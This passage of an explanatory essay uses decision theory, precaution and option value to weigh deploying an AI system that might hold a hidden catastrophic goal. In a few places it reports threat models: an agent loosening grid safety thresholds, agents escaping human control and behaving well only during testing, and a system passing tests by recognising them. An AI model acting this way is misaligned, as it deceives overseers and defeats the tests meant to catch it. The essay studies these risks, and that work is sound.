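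Stewart shows that Peterson's theorem can be extended to incommensurable outcomes. Peterson had sketched how this might be done, but Boyer-Kassem doubted that it was possible. Stewart starts only from which options are acceptable in a given set, without assuming that the decision maker ranks them. Two options may both be acceptable because they are equally good or because they can't be compared. He also allows for events whose probabilities can't be compared.

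Stewart then replaces the Archimedean condition with a much weaker one. It requires only one pair of actions in which the action sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable. Both actions must have the same possible outcomes, one of which is catastrophic and none of which is negligibly unlikely. Even this condition contradicts Peterson's weaker principle. Steel's objection does not apply to it because it requires no exact offset, and it does not assume that all outcomes are comparable.

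This is a sound answer to Boyer-Kassem's objections as he stated them, but it may not persuade a committed advocate of precaution. The principle never permits the riskier action in such a pair, while Stewart's condition requires that it sometimes be acceptable, so a contradiction is to be expected. An advocate can reject the condition, but the theorem shows that they could then never choose the ambitious version, however great its benefits, over the modest one.

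Neither theorem shows that maximin is incoherent. Both versions of the system could lose 1,000, so maximin ranks them equally and does not imply Peterson's principle. It would still rank them equally if the ambitious version had a 90% chance of catastrophe, which is a different and perhaps worse fault than incoherence.

Stewart suggests a compromise for a decision maker who cannot settle on one probability but can exclude some. The developer first keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one of the remaining probabilities. From those, it chooses the option whose lowest expected value across those probabilities is highest. In the running example, the choice depends on which values of p the developer considers permissible.

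| Permissible values of p | Lowest expected value of full deployment | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 45 | Deploy fully |
| 1% to 20% | −120 | Do not deploy |
| 0% to 100% | −1,000 | Do not deploy |

Deploying to a fraction multiplies the values in the middle column by that fraction, so it is never the best choice here. If the developer cannot rule out any probability, the rule gives the same answer as maximin. Otherwise it forbids deployment only if the highest probability in the range is above the break-even figure of 9.1%. Gardiner's first condition then becomes a matter of degree, which seems right, since people rarely know nothing about a probability. But two developers who agree on everything except the most pessimistic reasonable estimate of p could reach opposite decisions.

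Paul Bartha and colleagues propose reversing the order, so that the decision maker first avoids catastrophe and then maximises expected value. That would rule out deployment in all three rows of the table. Stewart notes that some people will dislike both orders, because a vast advantage in safety ought to justify some sacrifice of expected value, and vice versa. He knows of no precise and coherent rule that captures this view.

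### Which hypotheses to admit

The result of any worst-case rule depends on which cases the decision maker allows. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who defends maximin as the proper form of precaution, accepts that decision makers must exclude far-fetched scenarios and that a principled cut-off is hard to find. One of his examples, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how much a single hypothesis can affect the decision.

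A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add iron acetate, which would harm the land animals that drink the water, or they can do nothing. Scientists hold three opinions about what would happen. The death of the lake has a value of −12 and the harm to the animals a value of −5.

| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
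| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if the iron is added. Minimax regret recommends adding the iron, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson thinks that doing nothing is the precautionary choice, because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. But maximin's recommendation depends on the opinion that the lake will die anyway. If the authorities dismissed that opinion, the worst outcomes would be −5 with the iron and −12 without it, and maximin would recommend adding the iron.

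A developer using maximin has the same problem with K. Fitting the system's behaviour cannot be enough to justify including a hypothesis, because by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem any reward function can be made to fit. Even an email spam filter's record is compatible with the hypothesis that its secret goal is to destroy humanity. If compatibility were enough, maximin would forbid every AI system that could do more harm than good under some hypothesis about its goal. A developer keen to deploy could likewise propose that the world will suffer a loss of 2,000 without its product, and maximin would then require deployment.

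Most philosophers who defend precaution therefore require a threat to have some minimum plausibility, a condition Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Hopster accepts the common view that a greater catastrophe justifies acting on less evidence, but only once the threat has met this minimum. The fear that 5G telephone networks will damage people's health does not meet it, however enormous the harm would be if the fear were true, because it has no credible scientific basis. But if there were good grounds to fear a catastrophe from technology that reflects sunlight to cool the planet, Hopster thinks even limited evidence should be enough to stop its use. By the same reasoning, K does not meet the minimum just because human extinction would be so terrible.

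David Resnik's account of plausibility partly clarifies which threats would qualify. He requires scientific arguments for a threat, which can draw on its coherence with existing knowledge, its explanatory power, analogies, precedents, precision and simplicity. He also separates plausibility from probability, so a very unlikely threat may still be plausible.

For an AI system, these criteria suggest that the developer should look for three things before admitting K: an account of how training could have produced the dangerous goal, a reason to think the system is or will be capable of pursuing it, and a believable route from deployment to an unrecoverable loss. Examples of similar systems pursuing unintended goals would strengthen the case. The grid agent meets this standard, since loosening the safety thresholds serves its objective, is within its power and could lead to a catastrophic blackout.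 The spam filter does not, because it can only sort email. Marklund and colleagues' theorem supports K only for systems that might have a fixed objective of the kind it covers.

Even with a standard like this, the developer has to decide how much evidence is enough. Carter and Peterson point out that a probability is different from the quality of the evidence behind it, and that it is unclear how to combine the two into a single verdict. Hopster illustrates this with a climate projection of an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, from a model that may itself be inadequate. For an AI system, a crude estimate of the probability of K might be 5% and a more careful one 0.5%. A developer that ignores anything below 1% would still have to decide whether to ignore K.

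Critics, including Peterson, also object that a cut-off makes decisions too sensitive to where it is set. This is a fair objection to maximin. With a cut-off of 1%, a developer who put p at 0.9% would ignore K and deploy to everyone, while one who put it at 1.1% would deploy to nobody. Hopster replies that the precautionary principle takes all the evidence into account, and that some cases fall clearly on either side of the cut-off even if it is vague. His version can avoid much of the jump because it makes the remedy proportionate to the threat. As evidence for K accumulated, the developer could move from closer monitoring to tighter permissions and finally to withdrawal.

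Another approach is to give evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety. John Harris and Søren Holm objected that this would distort people's beliefs over time and do more harm than good. One answer is that science aims at truth while regulation aims at preventing harm, so they can use different standards. On that view, researchers who investigate an AI system's goal should weigh the evidence for G and K evenly, but the people who decide on deployment may act on K long before the researchers would call it established.

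### Precautionary proposals for advanced AI

Stewart mentions AI only once, when he asks whether slowing down research would help prevent human extinction or would delay great improvements in the lives of millions. He cites *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter whose signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It also said developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Like the Wingspread statement, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed.

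*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) makes a more specific proposal about long-term planning agents, which are designed to choose plans according to how well they serve a goal over a long period. The paper argues that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have an incentive to escape human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger, partly because the agent could behave well during testing. It concludes that governments should not permit developers to build such agents and should strictly control the resources needed to make them.

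This ban goes further than refusing to deploy, since it would stop the developer before it had a system to test. Gardiner's conditions partly support it. If tests cannot reveal the danger, they cannot supply a reliable probability either, and a permanent loss of human control is clearly an unacceptable outcome. The requirement that people care little about the gains is harder to meet, because an agent that plans well over long periods might be extremely useful. But the ban would not cover other kinds of AI system, and if those could provide most of the same benefits, society would give up fairly little by doing without the agents.

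## The case for waiting: the irreversibility effect and quasi-option value

A developer that holds a system back can still deploy it later, perhaps after learning more about the system's goal, but one that deploys it and then learns that K is true cannot recover what it has lost. The rules discussed so far mostly treat deployment as a one-time decision, so they give this difference no weight. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 how to account for it.

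### The two-period model

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects that do an uncertain amount of damage to the environment. They concluded that in some important cases the uncertainty itself reduces a project's net benefits, so an efficient policy would restrict the project to some extent. Henry called this result the "irreversibility effect".

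Later economists usually explain it with a planner who owns a tract of wild land and decides in each of two periods whether to develop it. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. At first, the planner knows what each choice would bring in the first period but not in the second, and learns the rest by the time the second period starts. For example, a forest might turn out to contain a plant that cures a disease, or nothing of much use.

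Let u be the value of the first period and v the value of the second, with 1 for developed land and 0 for wild land. Let θ stand for whatever the planner does not yet know, and E for an expected value. The planner's prospects are then

- develop now: u(1) + E[v(1, θ)];
- preserve now and learn θ before choosing again: u(0) + E[max{v(0, θ), v(1, θ)}];
- preserve now and choose again without learning θ: u(0) + max{E[v(0, θ)], E[v(1, θ)]}.

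The last two differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. A planner who will learn θ can pick the better use of the land for each value of θ, and the expected value averages over those choices, whereas a planner who will learn nothing has to average first and then pick one use for all cases. Picking after learning is never worse on average, by Jensen's inequality. The value of developing now is the same with or without learning, because a planner who has already developed the land cannot act on the information.

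The prospect of information therefore raises the value of preserving but not the value of developing. Mäler and Fisher point out in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* that this can turn a decision to develop into a decision to preserve, but never the reverse. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces the uncertain benefits with their expected values, which amounts to assuming that the planner will learn nothing. Whenever the planner will learn something, the analysis is biased towards the irreversible act.

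Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, list the assumptions behind the proof. Besides irreversibility and uncertainty about the second period, they assume that benefits are proportional to the amount of land developed, so it is best to develop all of it or none. They also assume that developing the land does not affect what the planner learns. They find this plausible for wild species, since people discover a plant's medical uses by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. The assumption is more doubtful for AI systems, because some facts about a system may emerge only in use.

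### The running example with a second period

Suppose the running example has an early period in which full deployment earns b = 10 under either hypothesis, because the system does useful work before it does any harm. In the second period, the payoffs are as before, a gain of 100 under G and a loss of 1,000 under K. Deploying in the early period makes the loss under K unavoidable, even if the developer later withdraws the system. Before the second period, a test that does not require deployment reveals whether G or K is true.

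| Plan | G is true | K is true | Expected value if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | +110 | −990 | 55 |
| Wait, then deploy without a test | +100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, then deploy only if the test shows G | +100 | 0 | 95 |

With the test, waiting is worth 95 and deploying now is worth only 55. A developer who ignored the test would deploy at once, because deployment has an expected value of 45 in the second period and starting now earns an extra 10. But that 45 includes a 5% chance of a loss that the developer could avoid by waiting.

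In general, waiting for the test is worth (1 − p)B and deploying now is worth b + (1 − p)B − pC. Waiting is therefore better when

pC > b.

Here pC is 50 and b is 10. The gain B does not affect this comparison, because a developer that waits still collects it if G is true. In the choice between deploying and never deploying, however, a large enough B can justify almost any risk. The claim that the system would do enormous good is therefore an argument against waiting only if waiting would forfeit much of that good.

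A larger B often favours deploying now, because a system that does more good in total probably does more good in each period, so b tends to rise with B. If B were 1,000 and b were 100, deploying now would be worth 1,000 and waiting 950. A longer test also weakens the case for waiting. If the test took five periods and the developer lost 10 in each, waiting would be worth the same as deploying now.

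The larger difficulty is that there may be no test at all. Waiting without one is worth 45, 10 less than deploying now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the planner's ignorance. Under partial identification, another year of the same behavioural tests would leave p at 5%. The case for waiting therefore depends on the chance of getting evidence that would separate G from K, such as a way of reading a system's goal from its internal workings. In this example, a 20% chance of a decisive test is enough to break even.

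### What quasi-option value measures

Arrow and Fisher used the term quasi-option value for the extra value that preserving the land has when the planner will learn more. The economist Michael Hanemann defined it precisely as the value of learning, given that the planner has kept the option open. In the running example, it is the value of waiting with the test minus the value of waiting without it, or 95 − 45 = 50.

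Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of the information in the decision as a whole. Without the test, the developer would deploy now, which is worth 55, so the prospect of the test improves its position by only 40. At p = 0.5%, deploying now is worth 104.5 and waiting for the test 99.5, so the developer deploys now and the test is worth nothing to it. Quasi-option value is still positive, at 5, because it measures what the test would have been worth if the developer had waited. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not a sufficient reason to wait.

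Arrow and Fisher also described quasi-option value as a subsidy. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning more would make the right choice if paid that amount to preserve the land. For the developer that compares 45 with 55, a subsidy of 50 would raise the value of preserving the land from 45 to 95, against 55 for developing it. But Mäler and Fisher warn that a planner who already takes future information into account needs no subsidy and would be misled by one, because it would count the value of that information twice.

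Investors use the term "option value" for something slightly different. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck considered a firm that can build a factory now or wait a period to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The firm cannot recover the factory's cost after building it. Their option value is what the firm gains from being able to choose between investing now and later, compared with having to invest now or never. Fisher, who had worked with Arrow, examined how this concept relates to his own in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). He later argued that the two were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not.

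Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the general relation between the two. It requires a third quantity, the simple option value, which is what a planner who has not acted now gains from being able to act later without having learned anything. Applied to the running example, Traeger's definitions give

- the net present value of deploying now instead of never, 55 − 0 = 55;
- the simple option value, 45 − 0 = 45;
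- the quasi-option value, 95 − 45 = 50;
- the Dixit–Pindyck option value, 95 − 55 = 40.

The developer should wait if the quasi-option value and the simple option value together exceed the net present value. Here they total 95 and the net present value is 55, so the developer should wait. But the quasi-option value alone is 50, so a developer that compared it directly with the net present value would wrongly deploy. The Dixit–Pindyck value is easier to use because it is already net of what the developer would give up. The developer should wait if it is positive and, if it is zero, follow the ordinary rule of deploying only if the net present value is positive.

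One of Traeger's examples adds impatience. A project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so investing now has an expected net value of 1. An investor who waits can learn which payoff is coming and invest only if it is 4, which gives an even chance of a net gain of 3 one period later. If the investor values a gain of 1 next period at β today, waiting is worth 1.5β, which is better than investing now only if β is above two thirds. In the developer's problem, b can include this loss from receiving the benefits late.

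### How large it is in practice

Few studies have estimated quasi-option values for real decisions, and their results vary widely. Albers, Fisher and Hanemann (1996) applied the model to Khao Yai National Park in Thailand. They divided the park into four plots and considered three periods of twelve years. The value of preservation depended partly on whether a viable population of elephants survived. As Mäler and Fisher describe the results, the option value was only 1.6% of the total value of the land, but it changed the best use of one plot. Planners using expected values would have developed that plot and halved the local parkland.

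The OECD chapter also cites Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to people abroad. A small survey it cites, about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, found a much larger effect. The 158 respondents put the cost of committing now, instead of waiting a year to learn more, at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

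In the running example, quasi-option value is more than half the value of waiting. This is partly because the test is perfect and arrives after a single period, and partly because the invented outcomes are so far apart. Mäler and Fisher expect option values to be large when the possible outcomes diverge widely and much of the uncertainty concerns the near future. Almost any catastrophic hypothesis involves widely divergent outcomes.

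### When p is known only within a range

The table below repeats the calculation for other values of p. If the developer waits without a test and p is 20%, it does not deploy in the second period either, so that plan is worth 0.

| p | Deploy now | Wait without a test | Wait for the test | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 89 | 99 | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | 55 | 45 | 95 | 50 | 40 |
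| 20% | −110 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

At p = 1%, pC equals b and the developer is indifferent between deploying now and waiting. At any higher p, waiting is better. A developer who can say only that p lies between 1% and 20% can therefore decide to wait without narrowing the range. With the test, Stewart's compromise rule favors waiting whether the range is 1% to 5% or 1% to 20%, though it gave opposite answers for those ranges without the test.

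The quasi-option value rises with p to a peak of 90.9, where the developer would be undecided about deploying in the second period without the test, and then falls. At lower p, the developer would otherwise deploy, and the test is worth pC because it can prevent a mistaken deployment. At higher p, the developer would otherwise hold back, and the test is worth (1 − p)B because it can show that the system is safe to deploy.

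If the range extends below 1%, neither plan is best for every p, but deploying by mistake can lose much more than waiting by mistake. A developer that waits when K is certainly false loses 10, while one that deploys when p is 20% loses 190 in expected value.

Economists use the term "ambiguity" for this kind of uncertainty, in which no single probability distribution is credible. The OECD chapter argues that the framework still applies, because waiting may produce better information about the probabilities themselves. A discovery can therefore be useful without revealing the system's goal. Suppose a cautious developer judges each plan by its lowest expected value and starts with a probability range of 1% to 20%. If it had no prospect of a test, it would not deploy. If research on how training produces goals then lowered the top of the range to 5%, deployment in the second period would be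 worth at least 45, and the developer would deploy.

Ambiguity can also hide the value of learning. If the developer cannot exclude any value of p, the lowest expected value of waiting for the test is 0, because K may be certain. The lowest expected value of never deploying is also 0, so a developer who ranks options by their lowest expected value would be indifferent between them. Yet waiting is better, because it does as well as never deploying if K is true and gains 100 if G is true. This comparison requires no probabilities. Anyone who would refuse to deploy on precautionary grounds should therefore prefer to wait for a decisive test, as long as the test is safe and cheap.

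### Why the prospect of a test shrinks the hedge

Minimax regret recommended deploying to 9.1% in the one-period example, and the prospect of a test changes this too. Suppose that the developer deploys to a fraction δ in the first period, with harm proportional to that fraction, and then follows the test. If G is true, the best plan was to deploy fully at once, for 110. The developer gets 10δ early and 100 later, so its regret is 10(1 − δ). If K is true, the best plan was never to deploy. The developer gains 10δ and loses 1,000δ, so its regret is 990δ. The two are equal when

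10(1 − δ) = 990δ, so δ = b / C = 1%.

The early benefit does not cause any of this reduction. Without a test, the regrets would be 110(1 − δ) and 990δ, and the fraction would be 10%, slightly more than in the one-period example.

A hedge protects the developer against both holding back a safe system and deploying a dangerous one. Without the test, a developer that holds back a safe system loses 110. With the test, it learns that the system is safe in time to deploy in the second period, and loses only the 10 it could have earned earlier. The loss from deploying a dangerous system is unchanged, so balancing the two regrets requires a much smaller deployment. The fraction deployed again equals the probability at which deploying now breaks even, which the test lowers from 10% to 1%.

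The hedge also becomes barely worthwhile, because deploying to 1% of users lowers the largest regret only from 10 to 9.9. A fixed cost of more than 0.1 for dividing the users would make waiting better.

In Manski's school district, which used adaptive minimax regret, pupils who missed the summer programme could not take it after the district had learned that it worked, so they lost the whole benefit. But in the running example, users who wait get nearly all of the benefit later. If most of a system's benefits would go to people who cannot wait, such as patients who would die in the meantime, the developer's problem is more like the school district's, and the prospect of a test reduces the hedge much less.

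### When the irreversibility effect fails

The irreversibility effect holds most reliably when the choice is all or nothing. If a planner must develop all of the land or none of it, and cannot undo development, the prospect of better information never makes it right to develop land that should otherwise be left alone. Publishing a model's weights is close to such a choice. A developer that can choose intermediate amounts has to check further conditions, because Hanemann showed that the result does not hold in general for them.

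Fisher and Krutilla describe one case in which it still holds. If the planner can divide the land into separate areas, and developing one does not change the benefits of developing another, the argument applies to each area. The prospect of information then reduces the share of the land that the planner should develop. They consider independence between areas the less plausible assumption. An AI developer who divides a deployment by users or tasks has the same problem if an accident in one group would harm the others.

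Larry Epstein gave a more general condition in 1980. It depends on how much an extra unit of first-period development changes the value of the second period, given the planner's beliefs at that point. Suppose this marginal value is a concave function of those beliefs, meaning that the average of its values at several beliefs is never more than its value at the average belief. Then better information never increases the best amount of early development. If the function is convex, better information never reduces that amount.

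The running example meets the condition. In the second period, the marginal value of having deployed earlier is the smaller of 0 and (1 − p)B − pC. It is 0 when the developer would want to deploy anyway, and negative when the developer would rather not have deployed. Without the test, p stays at 5% and the marginal value is 0, so deploying early is worthwhile for its benefit of 10. With the test, there is a 95% chance that p falls to zero, making the marginal value 0, and a 5% chance that p rises to one, making it −1,000. The average is −50, which outweighs the early benefit of 10.

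Mäler and Fisher show that the condition also holds whenever the benefits of the two periods are added together and each shows diminishing returns. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may occur without it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, including in some problems where one period's benefits depend on what happened in the other. But the effect fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are reluctant to exchange benefits in one period for benefits in another.

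Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich reached a related conclusion in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), which treats consumption that may cause damage as it accumulates. The prospect of better information has two effects. It gives people less reason to hold back now, because they will be able to manage the danger better later, but they may also want to keep more room to respond to bad news. For a common family of utility functions, the second effect prevails only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For a utility function u, risk aversion (−u″/u′) measures the dislike of risk, and prudence (−u‴/u″) measures how much more people set aside when the future is riskier. The running example avoids the issue because its payoffs are linear, but a developer that gave extra weight to large losses could not assume that the prospect of a test favours a smaller release.

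The effect can reverse if the decision can be undone at low cost. Suppose that p is 20% and that, contrary to the definition of K, the developer could avoid the whole loss by withdrawing the system before the second period, at a cost of 40. With no test coming, it would not deploy, because deploying and keeping the system would be worth −110, and deploying and then withdrawing it would be worth −30. With a test coming, it could deploy now and withdraw only if K proved true, which would be worth 82, compared with 80 for waiting. The prospect of information is then a reason to deploy earlier. Mäler and Fisher find that when undoing development has a constant cost per unit, better information may increase or decrease early development.

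The case for waiting thus depends heavily on whether the harm would come before the developer could stop it, which the developer may not know. Mäler and Fisher show that a planner who is unsure whether a change is irreversible should make a smaller change than if it were certainly reversible, and a smaller one still as irreversibility becomes more likely, even if no new information is coming. In the running example with p at 5%, suppose that with probability q the loss under K would already be unavoidable when the test result arrived, and that otherwise the developer could withdraw the system at no cost. Waiting is then better when 50q is more than 10, which means when the chance that withdrawal would come too late is above 20%.

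Precaution can also be irreversible. In climate policy, according to the OECD chapter, a government that delays may face permanent warming, while one that acts may spend money it cannot recover on a problem that turns out to be small. The prospect of learning is a reason to avoid both commitments. Charles Kolstad analysed these opposing effects in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), as did Alistair and David Ulph in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997). The irreversibility of emissions strengthens the case for early cuts only if governments might later want to undo past emissions, not just stop adding to them. K clearly meets the corresponding test, since a developer that learned K was true would wish it had deployed nothing.

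But waiting may still have large costs. If the developer had to spend a further, unrecoverable amount s in order to wait, for instance on keeping an idle system secure, waiting would be better only if pC exceeded b + s. With p at 5%, this means s would have to be below 40. The developer might also lose the opportunity by waiting, because a competitor could take the market or a disease could spread beyond control. If there were a 42% chance that the whole gain of 100 would be gone by the second period, waiting for the test would be worth about 55, no more than deploying now.

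## The case for deploying when expected benefits outweigh the risk

A developer that refused every risk of catastrophe would have to give up even a very large benefit to avoid a tiny risk. People who would deploy despite some chance of K argue that the developer should weigh that chance against the gains, as the expected-value rule requires. The rule's break-even probability, 9.1% in the running example, depends only on the ratio of C to B, so much of the argument is about how the gains from advanced AI compare with everything people already have.

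### How much risk the gains could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10%, compared with the 2% a year Americans are used to, and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss of life from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should never start.

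As people get richer, they value their lives more, and eventually the 1% risk is no longer worth taking. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value and which Jones measures by γ. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2 or more, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume.

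| Curvature (γ) | Best number of years to use AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. If everyone survives, consumption grows by 10% a year or, in an extreme version, immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

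| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because utility from consumption is already approaching its upper limit. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk to 29%. That limit does not apply to extra years of life, which Jones describes as being in the same units as the risk of extinction.

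These figures are break-even probabilities of the form B / (B + C), where C is the value of the future without AI and B is what AI would add to it. A cutoff of 4.9% means C is about 19 times B, and a cutoff of 29% means C is about 2.4 times B. The running example's ratio of 10 lies between these. On this account, a system that would only make people richer justifies a risk of a few per cent at most, unless utility is close to logarithmic. But a system that would greatly extend life might justify a much higher risk.

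Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs for acceptable risk. He also notes that it may be best to delay using AI while the risk can still be reduced.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument from longer lives much further. Some critics liken the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, to Russian roulette. Bostrom, a philosopher, thinks it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would permanently lower their death rate to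 that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

The cutoff depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a cutoff of 33%.

Both figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers launching later, after safety research has reduced the risk. People die in the meantime at an annual rate m₀, which falls to m₁ after a successful launch, and research reduces the risk at a rate r. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

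(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Putting Bostrom's death rates and a starting risk of 50% into the formula gives these results.

| Fall in risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The delay is longest at the middle rate because slow research achieves too little to be worth waiting for, while fast research is soon complete. If the risk instead starts at 5%, as in much of the running example, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once at the two slower rates and to wait about seven months at the fastest.

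Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, because researchers can then study the actual system. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for some months, or a few years, before full deployment. The developer in the running example has already built its system, so Bostrom's analysis may well favour a short pause, provided research during the pause would reduce the risk.

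He also adds safety tests to the model. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. But if a dangerous system passes because it recognises the tests, the policy would launch it as quickly as a safe one.

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because they leave out future generations. Jones's results suggest that including them could move the answer in either direction. When he gives the future more weight, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more value. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

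### Whether standing still is safe

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that someone who cared only about humanity's survival might still want faster progress. It distinguishes state risk, which comes from living with a given level of technology (such as one that includes nuclear weapons), from transition risk, which comes from developing something new.

Faster progress reduces state risk because the world spends less time at each dangerous stage of technology. Suppose one stage carries a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe. If it lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5%, and if it lasts 25 years, the total is about 4.9%. Staying at that stage forever would eventually make a catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through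 the nuclear stand-offs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of them would presumably end in disaster.

The argument requires later stages to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think they may be, because people in richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The annual risk could then rise at first and fall later as the world gets richer, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises the risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

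The philosopher David Thorstad objected to a 2020 draft in which consumption drove the risk. According to a *Summary* of his argument, he thought new technology was the more plausible cause, in which case the draft gave little reason to expect the risk to fall. In the 2024 version, the risk depends directly on technology, and good policy can still reduce it. But good policy requires people to notice the danger and be able to respond. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that people may never respond if an AI system's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk.

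The argument is also weaker for a single deployment than for technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster progress reduces risk when it speeds up everything that affects the risk, including protective measures, by the same amount. A new AI system would probably speed up some technologies much more than others. K is also closer to a transition risk, since the loss comes from releasing this system, whatever the pace of progress before it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can help or harm when the risk is a transition risk, and that stopping can reduce the risk by avoiding the dangerous experiment.

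State risk is therefore a reason to deploy only if, supposing G is true, the system would make the world safer from some other danger. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against such background dangers. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he considers any such figure very speculative.

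### When not deploying could also be catastrophic

So far, not deploying has had a payoff of 0 in the running example. Suppose instead that not deploying results in a loss of D = 1,000 if G is true, because a safe system would have prevented a disaster of that size.

| Payoff | G is true | K is true |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | +100 | −1,000 |
| Do not deploy | −1,000 | 0 |

If harm is proportional to the fraction deployed, δ, the regret under G is now (B + D)(1 − δ), because holding back forgoes the gain and also suffers the disaster. The regret under K is still Cδ. The two are equal when

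δ* = (B + D) / (B + D + C) = 1,100 / 2,100 ≈ 52%.

The fraction was 9.1% when D was zero. The hedge is also worth more than before, because it reduces the largest regret to 524, compared with 1,000 for deploying fully and 1,100 for not deploying. The break-even probability has risen to 52% as well. At p = 20%, the expected value is −120 for full deployment and −800 for not deploying.

Holding back is no longer the maximin choice either. The worst-case loss is smallest, at 476, when the fraction is 48% and the payoffs under G and K are equal. But this depends on leaving the outside disaster out of the K column. A dangerous system would not prevent that disaster, so if K is true, the disaster may happen whether or not the developer deploys. If it is included, not deploying brings a loss of 1,000 under both hypotheses, and any deployment does worse than that under K. Not deploying is then the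 maximin choice again, while minimax regret still gives 52%, because a loss that occurs either way does not change the regret.

If C and D are both unlimited, neither rule can rank the choices. Not deploying has an unlimited loss under G, full deployment has one under K, and any partial deployment has one under both, since any fraction of an unlimited loss is still unlimited. Every choice therefore has the same worst outcome, and minimax regret cannot separate them either because their largest regrets are all unlimited.

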